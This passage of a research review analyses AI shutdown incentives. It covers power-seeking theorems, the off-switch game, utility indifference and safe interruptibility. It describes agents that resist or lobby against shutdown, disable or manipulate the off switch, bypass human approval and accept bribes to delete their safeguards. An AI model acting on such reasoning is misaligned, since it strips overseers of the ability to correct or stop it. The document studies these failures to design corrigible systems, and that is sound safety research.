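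Another objection is that an agent acts on its actual goal, not on shuffled versions of it. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 is not merely lucky to have avoided the reverse values. Having the additional options of blackmailing or murdering her doesn't make that person much more likely to do harm. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that their count gives equal weight to every shuffled goal although designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that it may still be hard to find goals that don't encourage bad behaviour.

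### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, not necessarily the one its trainers rewarded, and that it is equally likely to learn any goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fit the agent's training equally well. When the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent ignores it and runs to the end.

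The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't reach any of the states it saw in training. Training didn't restrict the rewards of these new states, so swapping those rewards between states gives another goal that still fits the training. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent collects the off state's reward only once.

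Suppose shutting down is best under some goal, but the agent could instead go to a state that it can revisit repeatedly. If its discounted number of visits there is more than 1, the off state must have the higher reward, since otherwise carrying on would be better. If we swap the two rewards, the agent carries on, because it can then collect the higher reward repeatedly instead of getting the lower one once by shutting down. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that do not, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

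More states qualify as the agent becomes more patient. If the agent takes ten steps to reach a state and five more for each return, the discounted number of visits is 0.95 at γ = 0.9 and 18.6 at γ = 0.99, so the state counts towards n only at γ = 0.99.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions about the off state's reward. The next table shows how the result changes for an agent with γ = 0.99 that can go straight to any of nine other states and stay there. In each case, rewards are uniformly distributed over the given range.

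| Payoff from being off | Rewards in all other states | Goals for which being off is best |
|---|---|---|
| A random reward at every step, from the same range | Any range | 10% |
| Always 0 | −1 to 1 | 0.2% |
| Always 0 | 0 to 1 | 0% |
| Always 0 | −1 to 0 | 100% |
| A random reward, once, from the same range | 0 to 1 | Almost 0% |
| A random reward, once, from the same range | −1 to 0 | 96% |

In Krakovna and Kramar's case, where rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent is rewarded only once for being off, the share of goals that favour shutdown is far below their upper bound of 1 in 10. With negative rewards, nearly all goals favour it. The number of alternatives is the same in both cases, so the value a designer gives to being off can matter more than how many other things the agent could do.

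### Are all these goals equally likely?

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. On this assumption, an agent that has never seen an albino snake is as likely to learn to steal an unattended one as to walk away. A person seeing one for the first time probably wouldn't steal it, because they have learned from other situations what theft is. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn to represent general features such as theft and danger, so a model that refuses to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. It may likewise recognise a new shutdown request as similar to ones it has learned to comply with, especially if the request is urgent and well justified.

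Suppose there are nine alternatives to shutdown, and training makes a goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of the nine goals one gets by swapping. The chance that the agent learns the goal that favours shutdown is w/(w + 9). This is 10% if w is 1, as Krakovna and Kramar assume, 69% if w is 20, and 90% if w is 81. Training can also push w below 1, for instance if it consistently rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping halfway.

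Thorstad's objection seems right about the equal weights, and without them the theorem gives no probability for real systems. But the objection doesn't establish that w is large for shutdown. Thorstad agrees that it would be worrying if current training included little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and says that adding more would be a sensible response. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* addresses the related question of how fragile good behaviour is in an agent that does not resist shutdown.

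Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal behaviour, and they point out that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained agents do not optimise reward, so conclusions about optimal agents may not apply to trained ones. According to *The Veto Variable*, whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost is an open empirical question.

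The theorems still show that, under many goals, an agent needs only patience and a choice of other outcomes to have a reason to avoid shutdown. If a capable agent is willing to be switched off, there must be a specific reason, such as the reward its designers gave the off state or what it learned in training. Developers therefore have to show that they have provided such a reason, but the theorems do not show that they will fail to provide one.

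### When staying on gives more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids the assumptions about rewards that accumulate over time. His agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes, and its goals are random in the weak sense that no outcome is special in advance, no goal is impossible, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. One position gives more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

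The result is stronger if the extra power helps with every goal, as money or computing capacity might. The agent is then almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Once an agent is off, only one probability distribution over outcomes is left. If a running agent could produce the same distribution by doing nothing, staying on keeps that option and usually adds others. It has no reason to stop early, just like the agent that could collect the same lump sum at any time up to its deadline.

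Most real choices are less simple because gaining some options means losing others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first position, where its chance of a perfect outcome is 100% instead of 92%. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 25% instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

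Tarsney's result therefore supports the prediction that an agent would rather be on than off if nothing else is at stake. It is much less informative about whether the agent would give up some of its opportunities in order to reduce the risk of shutdown. He expects his theorems to give better predictions for agents that have a good chance of gaining almost complete control, since nearly any goal would benefit from that. Where other people and agents can push back, seeking power has drawbacks and the theorems are less informative. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

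The comparison between being on and being off also assumes that an idle agent can get the same outcome as one that is off. A designer can break that assumption by penalizing the agent for every step it runs, or by offering it a reward that it can collect only by stopping now.

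## An off switch held by a person who knows something

The agents in the last section knew their own goals and learned nothing from a shutdown except that their rewards had ended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to study an agent that can learn something from a shutdown. The agent wants whatever a certain person wants, but doesn't know exactly what that is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principles behind this approach: the agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

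### The value of letting someone say no

The agent has a plan that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution for it. The agent has three choices:

- carry out the plan without asking, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, by announcing the plan and waiting while the person either allows it (worth U) or switches the agent off (worth 0).

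A person who judges correctly allows the plan whenever U is at least 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person, the agent can get at most max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) recounts an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. As far as it knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Δ is therefore 8, which equals the loss that her refusals prevent, an average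 of 20 in the other 40% of cases.

Δ is the value of the information in Alice's answer, which the agent in the off-switch game gets by giving her the chance to stop it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. In a bandit problem, the agent instead learns by continuing and stops learning when it retires, which is why an uncertain task carries an exploration premium.

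The gap V − M shows the same thing. It is 10 before Alice answers, since being off is worth 0. If she refuses, the assistant expects the booking to be worth −20, so it is better off stopping. The assistant would learn nothing about the booking from a random shutdown, such as one caused by a lightning strike. Waiting through a 40% risk of lightning would be worth only 6, so the assistant would rather book at once.

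The assistant has no reason to switch itself off, either. If the booking were worth between −60 and 40, an assistant that couldn't ask would do nothing. But asking is worth 8, because Alice would approve 40% of the time and those bookings would be worth 20 on average.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the booking is worth. Asking is then worth

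18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε,

which is more than 10 only if ε is below about 31%. At an error rate of 10%, the assistant expects the booking to be worth −13 after a refusal. At 40%, it still expects 5, so it would rather not give her the chance to refuse. It defers only as long as a refusal would convince it that the booking is a bad idea.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, restates that this approach requires people to be able to judge whether to shut the AI down and to act on that judgment. Conitzer doubts both, partly because people may be tempted to keep enjoying the benefits of a system they ought to stop.

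These failings affect the agent's incentive differently. If Alice wrongly refuses good bookings with probability δ and wrongly approves bad ones with probability η, the incentive in the hotel example becomes

Δ = 8(1 − η) − 18δ.

If Alice never refuses a good booking, Δ can't be negative, even if she approves every bad one. People who are too reluctant to press the switch therefore make it useless, but they don't give the agent a reason to disable it. Only wrongful refusals give it one, and if Alice catches every bad booking but refuses more than 44% of the good ones, the assistant will stop asking.

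The harm done by a person's mistakes also depends on how much is at stake when they make them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who errs mainly when little is at stake and approves a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means poorer judgment. With β at 10, Alice would approve a booking worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth 40 about 98% of the time. She would be wrong in about 14% of cases overall, which would lower the value of asking her by only 1.5. If she erred at the same rate regardless of the stakes, it would fall by 3.6.

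If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows a plan worth U, and π′ is its slope. C is the event that the person overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the person's approval tracks the value of the plan. The second is what the agent would lose if people overruled it at random. For a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, the first term is small, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler can't judge its driving. Giving the toddler an off switch would therefore be irresponsible.

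*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for more general kinds of human error, and likewise finds that deferring depends on how confident the agent is in its own decision and in the person's. According to *The Veto Variable*, Milli and colleagues showed that an agent can serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal instructions.

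### When the agent has learned enough

The incentive to defer weakens as the agent learns what the person wants. The table shows this for the hotel booking as the assistant rules out the worst values.

| Possible values of U | Acting at once | Deferring to a reliable person | Δ | Error rate above which the agent stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −20 to 60 | 20 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 10% |
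| −10 to 60 | 25 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 2.7% |
| 0 to 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Once the agent is sure that U is positive, it gains nothing by deferring, and any chance that the person will wrongly refuse gives it a reason to disable the switch. Some researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the agent is right about U, the person loses nothing, but an agent that is equally certain and wrong behaves the same way.

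A designer could encourage an agent to defer by keeping it uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an agent that treated its evidence about a customer's preferences as noisier than it was. This strengthened the agent's incentive to defer, but past a certain point it served the customer less well. The agent created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from, so the method may work worst for the most versatile agents.

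The agent may also learn about U without the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it might then disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself. In the hotel example, an investigation that reveals U but reduces the payoff by c is worth 18 − c, while asking is worth 18 − 26ε. With a 10% error rate, the assistant would prefer to investigate if c were less than 2.6. Better ways of learning what people want could therefore weaken an agent's reason to keep its switch.

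The game covers only one decision, but a real shutdown may also end other work. Suppose the assistant has other tasks worth 20 to Alice, and she switches it off whenever she dislikes a booking. Asking is then worth 18 + 0.6 × 20 = 30, the same as booking without asking. If the other tasks were worth any more, the assistant would bypass her. If Alice could reject the booking and leave the assistant running, Δ would return to 8. This matters more over a long horizon, because a shutdown would end more future work.

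### When the agent has the wrong beliefs

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the agent's model of human preferences contains a programming error. The off-switch game belongs to the CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) framework. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal odds, depending on preferences that only the person knows. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the reward function makes the agent value the bad outcome at 54 instead of −50.

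A faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever the person's preferences are, so no instruction can change its choice. In 5% of cases the person loses 50 as a result. That is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can hope to gain from the agent the rest of the time. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it.

The result improves if the programmers force the agent to obey. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the agent down if it begins the risky one. This policy is worth 1 if the agent works properly and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty agent will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can, and the expected result is then a loss again.

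Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the agent obeys every order for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts those orders. If the model predicts badly, the agent keeps obeying permanently. Carey replies that the check can fail. An agent that can't distinguish a particular good action from a bad one may predict every order correctly and still do the wrong thing once the trial ends. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will ignore every later shutdown command.

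The 10% in Carey's example is an assumption, so the example does not show how often such errors occur. But the weakness is serious, because people most need an off switch when something else in the system has gone wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately. The module should work even if the rest of the system contains large errors, and the agent should have some incentive to keep it and none to remove it.

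### Listening without obeying

Neth gives two reasons why even an agent without programming errors might not defer. The first is that it might not value information. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn something, because the evidence might mislead them. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated agent should allow for the possibility that it will update incorrectly. Neth argues that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

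The other reason is that people's signals can mislead, because people may lie, deceive themselves or be misheard. In Neth's example, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her signal is always right. If her signal is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

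This is consistent with Good's theorem, because an agent that defers learns the human's answer but also gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal. With an error rate of 2%, the assistant would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 after Alice refused. It would be willing to hear her answer, but it would make the booking regardless.

By the assistant's own estimate, a bad booking loses at most 10 and a good one gains up to 90, so one could argue that it is right to ignore her. Neth accepts that this is reasonable if the agent's initial beliefs are reasonable, but points out that designers turned to the off-switch game because they couldn't specify human preferences correctly. Specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. In a larger example, an agent goes ahead without asking because it is confident in its plan to stop climate change,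 which would also turn the sky permanently orange.

Neth's argument shows that uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference. It doesn't establish how often agents would refuse to defer, although Neth thinks misleading signals are common enough that the chance isn't negligible. That chance depends heavily on how bad the agent thinks the worst outcomes could be. An agent that sees a 99% chance that its plan is worth 40 and a 1% chance that it is worth −1,000 is even more confident than Neth's assistant that the plan is good. Yet it will defer to a person who errs up to 20% of the time.

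### What a shutdown request tells the agent

Rare disasters are also central to Thorstad's reply to Thornley that a shutdown request is evidence of danger. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something it has found but drops it when asked.

A request to stop should change the agent's mind less if people often make such requests for reasons other than danger. Suppose the plan has a 1% chance of being worth −1,000, and people ask the agent to stop in 90% of the cases where disaster is coming. If they also ask in 10% of harmless cases, a request should raise the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to 8.3%. The plan's expected value is then about −47, so the agent should stop. But if they ask in half of all harmless cases, for maintenance or to save money, a request should raise the estimate only to 1.8%. The plan's expected value is still about 21, so the agent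 has a reason to resist.

Routine shutdowns could thus weaken the evidence that an urgent one provides. Developers could prevent this by making emergency requests distinguishable from routine ones and using them sparingly. Thorstad similarly suggests letting people express how concerned they are.

Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about human preferences may dislike disobeying a request, regardless of what the request implies about the danger. This would help where the evidence is weak. Both replies assume that the agent interprets the request sensibly, which Carey's faulty agent fails to do.

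### When the agent knows things the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the person perfectly rational and the goal shared. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code it would use is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

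| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. The person's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and refuses only when it would crash the computer. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

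Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the person at first sees only the first digit, and the best policy is for the assistant always to ask, which has a value of 1. If the person sees the full version number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the value rises to 4/3. The person can then identify the single worst combination of version and code, but only if they can tell which type of code the assistant has. The assistant reveals this by asking only when it has the other type.

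Garber and colleagues prove that informing people can reduce deference, but they leave open how common this is in practice. They also prove that always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can report everything it has observed. Partial reporting doesn't reliably make deferring optimal. In some games, letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes the best policy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

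The assistant bypasses the person only when this serves their shared goal, but Garber and colleagues argue that the goal in the model may leave out some of what the person cares about. A developer who values oversight for its own sake might therefore accept a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. Full reporting by the assistant would avoid this loss, but it becomes harder as the agent's knowledge outgrows what a person can take in.

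### When asking has a cost

So far, the agent has lost nothing by asking. If a question lowers the agent's payoff by c, the hotel assistant should ask only if c is less than Δ, which is 8 when the booking is worth between −40 and 60 but only 0.5 in Neth's example. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that similarly ask a clarifying question only if the expected information is worth more than the cost of the interaction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many situations, and its agent learns from rewards to ask when the risks are high and to act alone when it is safe.

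Asking can also take time. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) examines whether agents remain willing to defer when several of them interact. Suppose a rival agent may take the last room while the assistant waits for Alice. If the chance of this is above 44%, asking is worth less than booking at once. If the rival reasons the same way, each agent may skip the question because it expects the other to skip it.

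Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, add questions to a bandit problem. An agent chooses repeatedly among several options. It sees the outcome of each try, but not how much a person values that outcome. It can ask about the person's preference for any option, and each question carries a penalty of 1. The usual index methods don't apply because asking about an option changes what the agent expects from trying it, much as the test and the second box were linked in an earlier example.

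Jeon and Van Roy measure performance by regret, the total reward that an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. They show that three common approaches all lose reward at a steady rate for ever:

- An agent that asks on a fixed schedule goes on paying for answers it no longer needs. With one question every 100 steps, it loses at least 10,000 over a million steps.
- An agent that gathers information for a set period and then never again may settle on the wrong option for good. In simulations with 16 options, this still happened after as many as 500 tries of every action.
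- Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. A question is never the best action in itself, so the agent never asks and chooses among the options at random.

Information-directed sampling does better because it weighs the reward an action is expected to lose against the information that action should provide, so it can ask a question to improve later decisions. Jeon and Van Roy prove that its average loss per step falls towards zero.

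That success creates a problem for shutdown that Jeon and Van Roy do not discuss. Each question adds at least 1 to the agent's regret, so an agent whose average loss falls to zero must ask less and less often. If it defers only to learn what people want, it will eventually almost stop deferring. Developers who want oversight to last would need to give the agent another reason to accept it, or ensure that important new uncertainties keep arising.

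Current language models do not seem to weigh the value of an answer in this way. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could either answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert, with a score penalty that varied. At the highest penalty, even a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer from the model, yet the models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases. When there was no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from −4 to 6.

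These were quiz questions, not decisions about preferences or shutdown, and a model that asks for help too often is not avoiding oversight. But if a model's requests for help barely depend on how reliable the helper is, developers can't count on the calculation behind Δ to make it defer when deferring matters most. In a related task, You et al. used an external rule to choose between the model's answer and the expert's by comparing their expected scores. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. Developers might similarly use a separate program to decide when an agent must consult a person, though that program would need good estimates of what is at stake.

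## Paying an agent for being shut down

An agent in the off-switch game accepts shutdown because of what it can learn from the person, so it becomes less willing as it has less left to learn. Another approach is to leave the agent's goals unchanged and compensate it for what it would lose by being shut down. This resembles severance pay, except that someone else decides when the agent stops. In our notation, the designer chooses M.

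### A payment that is right only once

Suppose an agent has γ = 0.9 and earns 0.6 per step, so V = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. It has a 50% chance of being shut down, and by interfering it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Either change shifts the probability by 0.4, so the agent will give up as much as 0.4 times the difference between V and M to make the change it prefers.

The table shows the results for payments of 5, 6 and 7. In the last column, the agent has learned that it can earn 0.8 per step, which raises V to 8.

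| Payment (M) | Most the agent gives up when V = 6 | Most the agent gives up when V = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 to prevent shutdown | 1.2 to prevent shutdown |
| 6 | Nothing | 0.8 to prevent shutdown |
| 7 | 0.4 to cause shutdown | 0.4 to prevent shutdown |

The payment of 6 no longer works, and the agent with a payment of 7 has gone from seeking shutdown to resisting it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. (They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off.)

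Soares and colleagues note that the payment must be more exact when the agent loses less by interfering. If the agent in the example above loses 0.2 by interfering whenever it stays on, any payment between 5.55 and 6.05 will stop it from interfering while V is 6. If it loses only 0.02, the payment must lie between 5.955 and 6.005. The payment must therefore become more precise as the agent gets better at interfering.

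*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates how different payoffs affect an agent that runs a car factory. A petrol car earns the agent 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car earns it 1 before the press. People will press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can divert a tenth of its production to lobbying for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied what an electric car earns after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a delay, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at 2 it did not lobby. Designers would have to find the payoff that stops the lobbying before they start the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about that too.

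A fixed payment can give an agent a reason to seek control of the shutdown button even before any news arrives. Suppose the first agent expects 0.6 per step because it is equally likely to earn 0.4 or 0.8, and it is about to find out which. A payment of 6 equals V, but if the agent can get itself shut down after bad news, its position is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7. The compensation then acts as a retirement option, and the agent would give up as much as 1 to control the button. This is an inference from the stopping model, and it implies that a learning agent's payment has to change as V does.

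### Making the payment follow V

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI then has a reason to seize the detonator, unless being blown up is worth as much to it as succeeding. Setting that value by hand would require knowing what the AI stood to gain. Armstrong instead proposes using a random event, such as a quantum measurement, to trigger the explosives. For each history up to that point, the designer shifts the utilities of the outcomes where the event occurs, or of those where it doesn't, so that the two averages match. The designer needs access to the AI's utility function but doesn't have to understand it.

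Soares and colleagues adapt the method to a shutdown button. Their agent acts once, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N for its work and a shutdown function U_S that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, it gets U_N. If someone does, it gets U_S plus a correction,

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

Both averages depend on the agent's first action. Suppose carrying on is worth 6, and U_S is 1 for shutting down and 0 for refusing. The correction is then 5, so being shut down is also worth 6. If the agent learns that carrying on is worth 8, the correction rises to 7.

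The agent gets the correction once someone presses the button, whether or not it then obeys. After the press, it gets 5 + 1 if it shuts down and 5 + 0 if it refuses, so it shuts down. The correction removes the agent's motive to influence the button, but the agent obeys because of U_S.

Holtman's version works with rewards at every step. When someone presses the button, the agent itself calculates what it could have earned under its old rewards, subtracts what it can earn under the new ones, and receives the difference. In the factory simulation, this agent made petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric cars after the button press. It did no lobbying, even when lobbying would have been very effective.

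### No care for successors or for the means of stopping

An indifferent agent gains nothing by preparing for shutdown, because the correction cancels any difference that preparation would make. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose carrying on is worth 6 to the agent, making the machines obey a stop command would reduce that to 5.99, and leaving them unstoppable would lower U_S by 1,000. The correction makes shutdown worth as much as carrying on in either case, so if the machines are unstoppable, it grows by about 1,000 and shutdown is still worth 6. The agent therefore leaves them unstoppable. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the loss from making them stoppable and however great the damage.

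Holtman's factory agent behaves similarly. It will not give up a single car to prevent a breakdown that would later leave it unable to make electric cars. It will also halt production in the sixth step to install a faster petrol line, even though the button press at the end of that step means it never uses the line.

Holtman tried two remedies. The first penalizes the agent heavily whenever an agent with the shutdown goal, put in the same position, could not achieve some minimum. With this penalty, the factory agent prevented the breakdown and built a second production line that it could stop. But the shutdown goal counts only finished cars, so the agent would still have no reason to make a line for petrol engines stoppable. The second remedy gives the agent only 90% of the correction. The agent then builds a stoppable line but also lobbies a little to delay shutdown. Compensating the agent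 with slightly less than V therefore makes it care somewhat about shutdown, but also makes it resist somewhat.

A third remedy, which Taylor proposed in 2016 and *Human Control* calls causal indifference, involves no payment. The agent plans for one world in which the shutdown instruction comes and another in which it doesn't, gives each a fixed weight, and ignores its own influence on which occurs. In the building site example, the damage of 1,000 now counts in full, so the agent makes the machines stoppable. It still has no particular reason to keep people well enough informed to give the right instruction.

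### Bets on the button

Under the correction of Soares and colleagues, the agent maximises what it expects if nobody presses the button. It can therefore gain by choosing when the button is pressed. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, and just watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the correction makes a shutdown worth 10 too, and the plan is worth 10 however the coin lands. An agent that can't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people press the button.

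Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call a related effect "effective disbelief". An agent that gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward. An indifferent agent would likewise accept a bet that wins 0.1 if nobody presses the button and loses 100 if someone does.

Holtman's agent calculates its payment from the state of the world at the moment of the press, so if it already knows the coin landed tails, the payment reflects tails and the arm gains it nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest another way to stop an agent from manipulating the event that determines its reward. Their robot checks ages at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people with wristbands, so it gives everyone a wristband. Their solution is to base the reward on whether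 the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. A designer could similarly base a shutdown payment on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this method doesn't work when people want to control the agent through the actual event.

Exact indifference is also fragile. In Holtman's simulation, the agent leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it would lower a step's production by 1%, but presses or disables it if doing so would raise production by 1%. Carey gives the example of an agent that can find another use for the button's hardware. When there is neither a gain nor a loss, indifference leaves the agent's choice undefined. If people were to break the tie, the agent would have to defer to them whenever an action affects the chance of shutdown, which could remove most of its autonomy.

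Holtman proposes making the button hard to disable. For example, the agent could need a steady supply of signed permission messages from a remote centre, and a missing message would count as a button press. The payment rule also needs protection. In one simulation, an outsider offered the agent free petrol cars to delete its correction, and it accepted an offer of six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its own rewards raised the number of cars it required to about 5,000. Holtman warns that a very large penalty could lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding against remote dangers, such as meteorites, or to give in to threats.

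### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Removing the motive to interfere does not by itself put people in control. *Human Control* considers a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can influence whether the person tells it to stop, and it can open a new chat window after they do. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: a request to shut down always leads to a complete shutdown, including any other agents it has created.
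- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off with it.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does not leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline, on average.

The third condition prevents an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. Together, the three conditions guarantee that the person is, on average, no worse off for having the agent. They still allow some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer and also talk people into giving it more computing power.

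Utility indifference achieves a weaker version, in which the agent obeys the requests it receives but might not obey one that its own plans ensure it never receives. Even that requires four assumptions: an indifferent agent leaves the person vigilant, it remains able to obey regardless of what it did earlier, both instructions are always possible, and shutdown is never harmful. The first two assume much of what a designer would want the method to achieve.

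A second property, shutdown alignment, requires only that the agent shut down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks it to. A chatbot could meet this condition by manipulating the person's request, working out what they really want and doing the opposite of what they say. This serves the person well until they just want the chatbot to obey. *Human Control* proves that obedience and vigilance are exactly what protects people against such changes of mind, provided the changes don't make them less vigilant.

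*Human Control* also proposes an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions. But vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the person, and a designer who could specify that would need a shutdown button much less.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong instead changed how an agent learns from interruptions. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, the key is to treat an interruption as internal to the agent and not as something its environment does to it. In Orseau and Armstrong's setting, an interruption forces a particular action on the agent but does not end its activity.

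A small example, constructed for this report, shows the difference. An agent with γ = 0.9 can take a job that gives a reward of 6 at once, or start another that gives 10 if it finishes on the next step. Half the time, people make the agent turn back before it finishes the second job, and it gets nothing. Some learning methods, such as Sarsa, update the value of starting the second job using the action that actually followed. This gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent learns to take the first job, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning uses the best action available on the next step, whatever the agent did. This gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent keeps starting the second job and letting people turn it back.

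The second agent gets no compensation and earns less than it could. It tolerates interruptions because its estimates never include them. Hudson (*Corrigibility Transformation*, 2026) points out that this approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. An agent that plans with a fuller description could predict an interruption as it would any other event.

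### Rewarding the choice instead of the outcome

Hudson's own method converts almost any goal into one that accepts shutdown and other changes of goal. It has three parts:

- With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any shutdown request, and refusing is free.
- Its reward for an action is the long-run value it predicts under its original goal if it takes that action and refuses. It gets a small bonus if it chooses to accept.
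- It cares only about this immediate reward, so its discount factor is 0.

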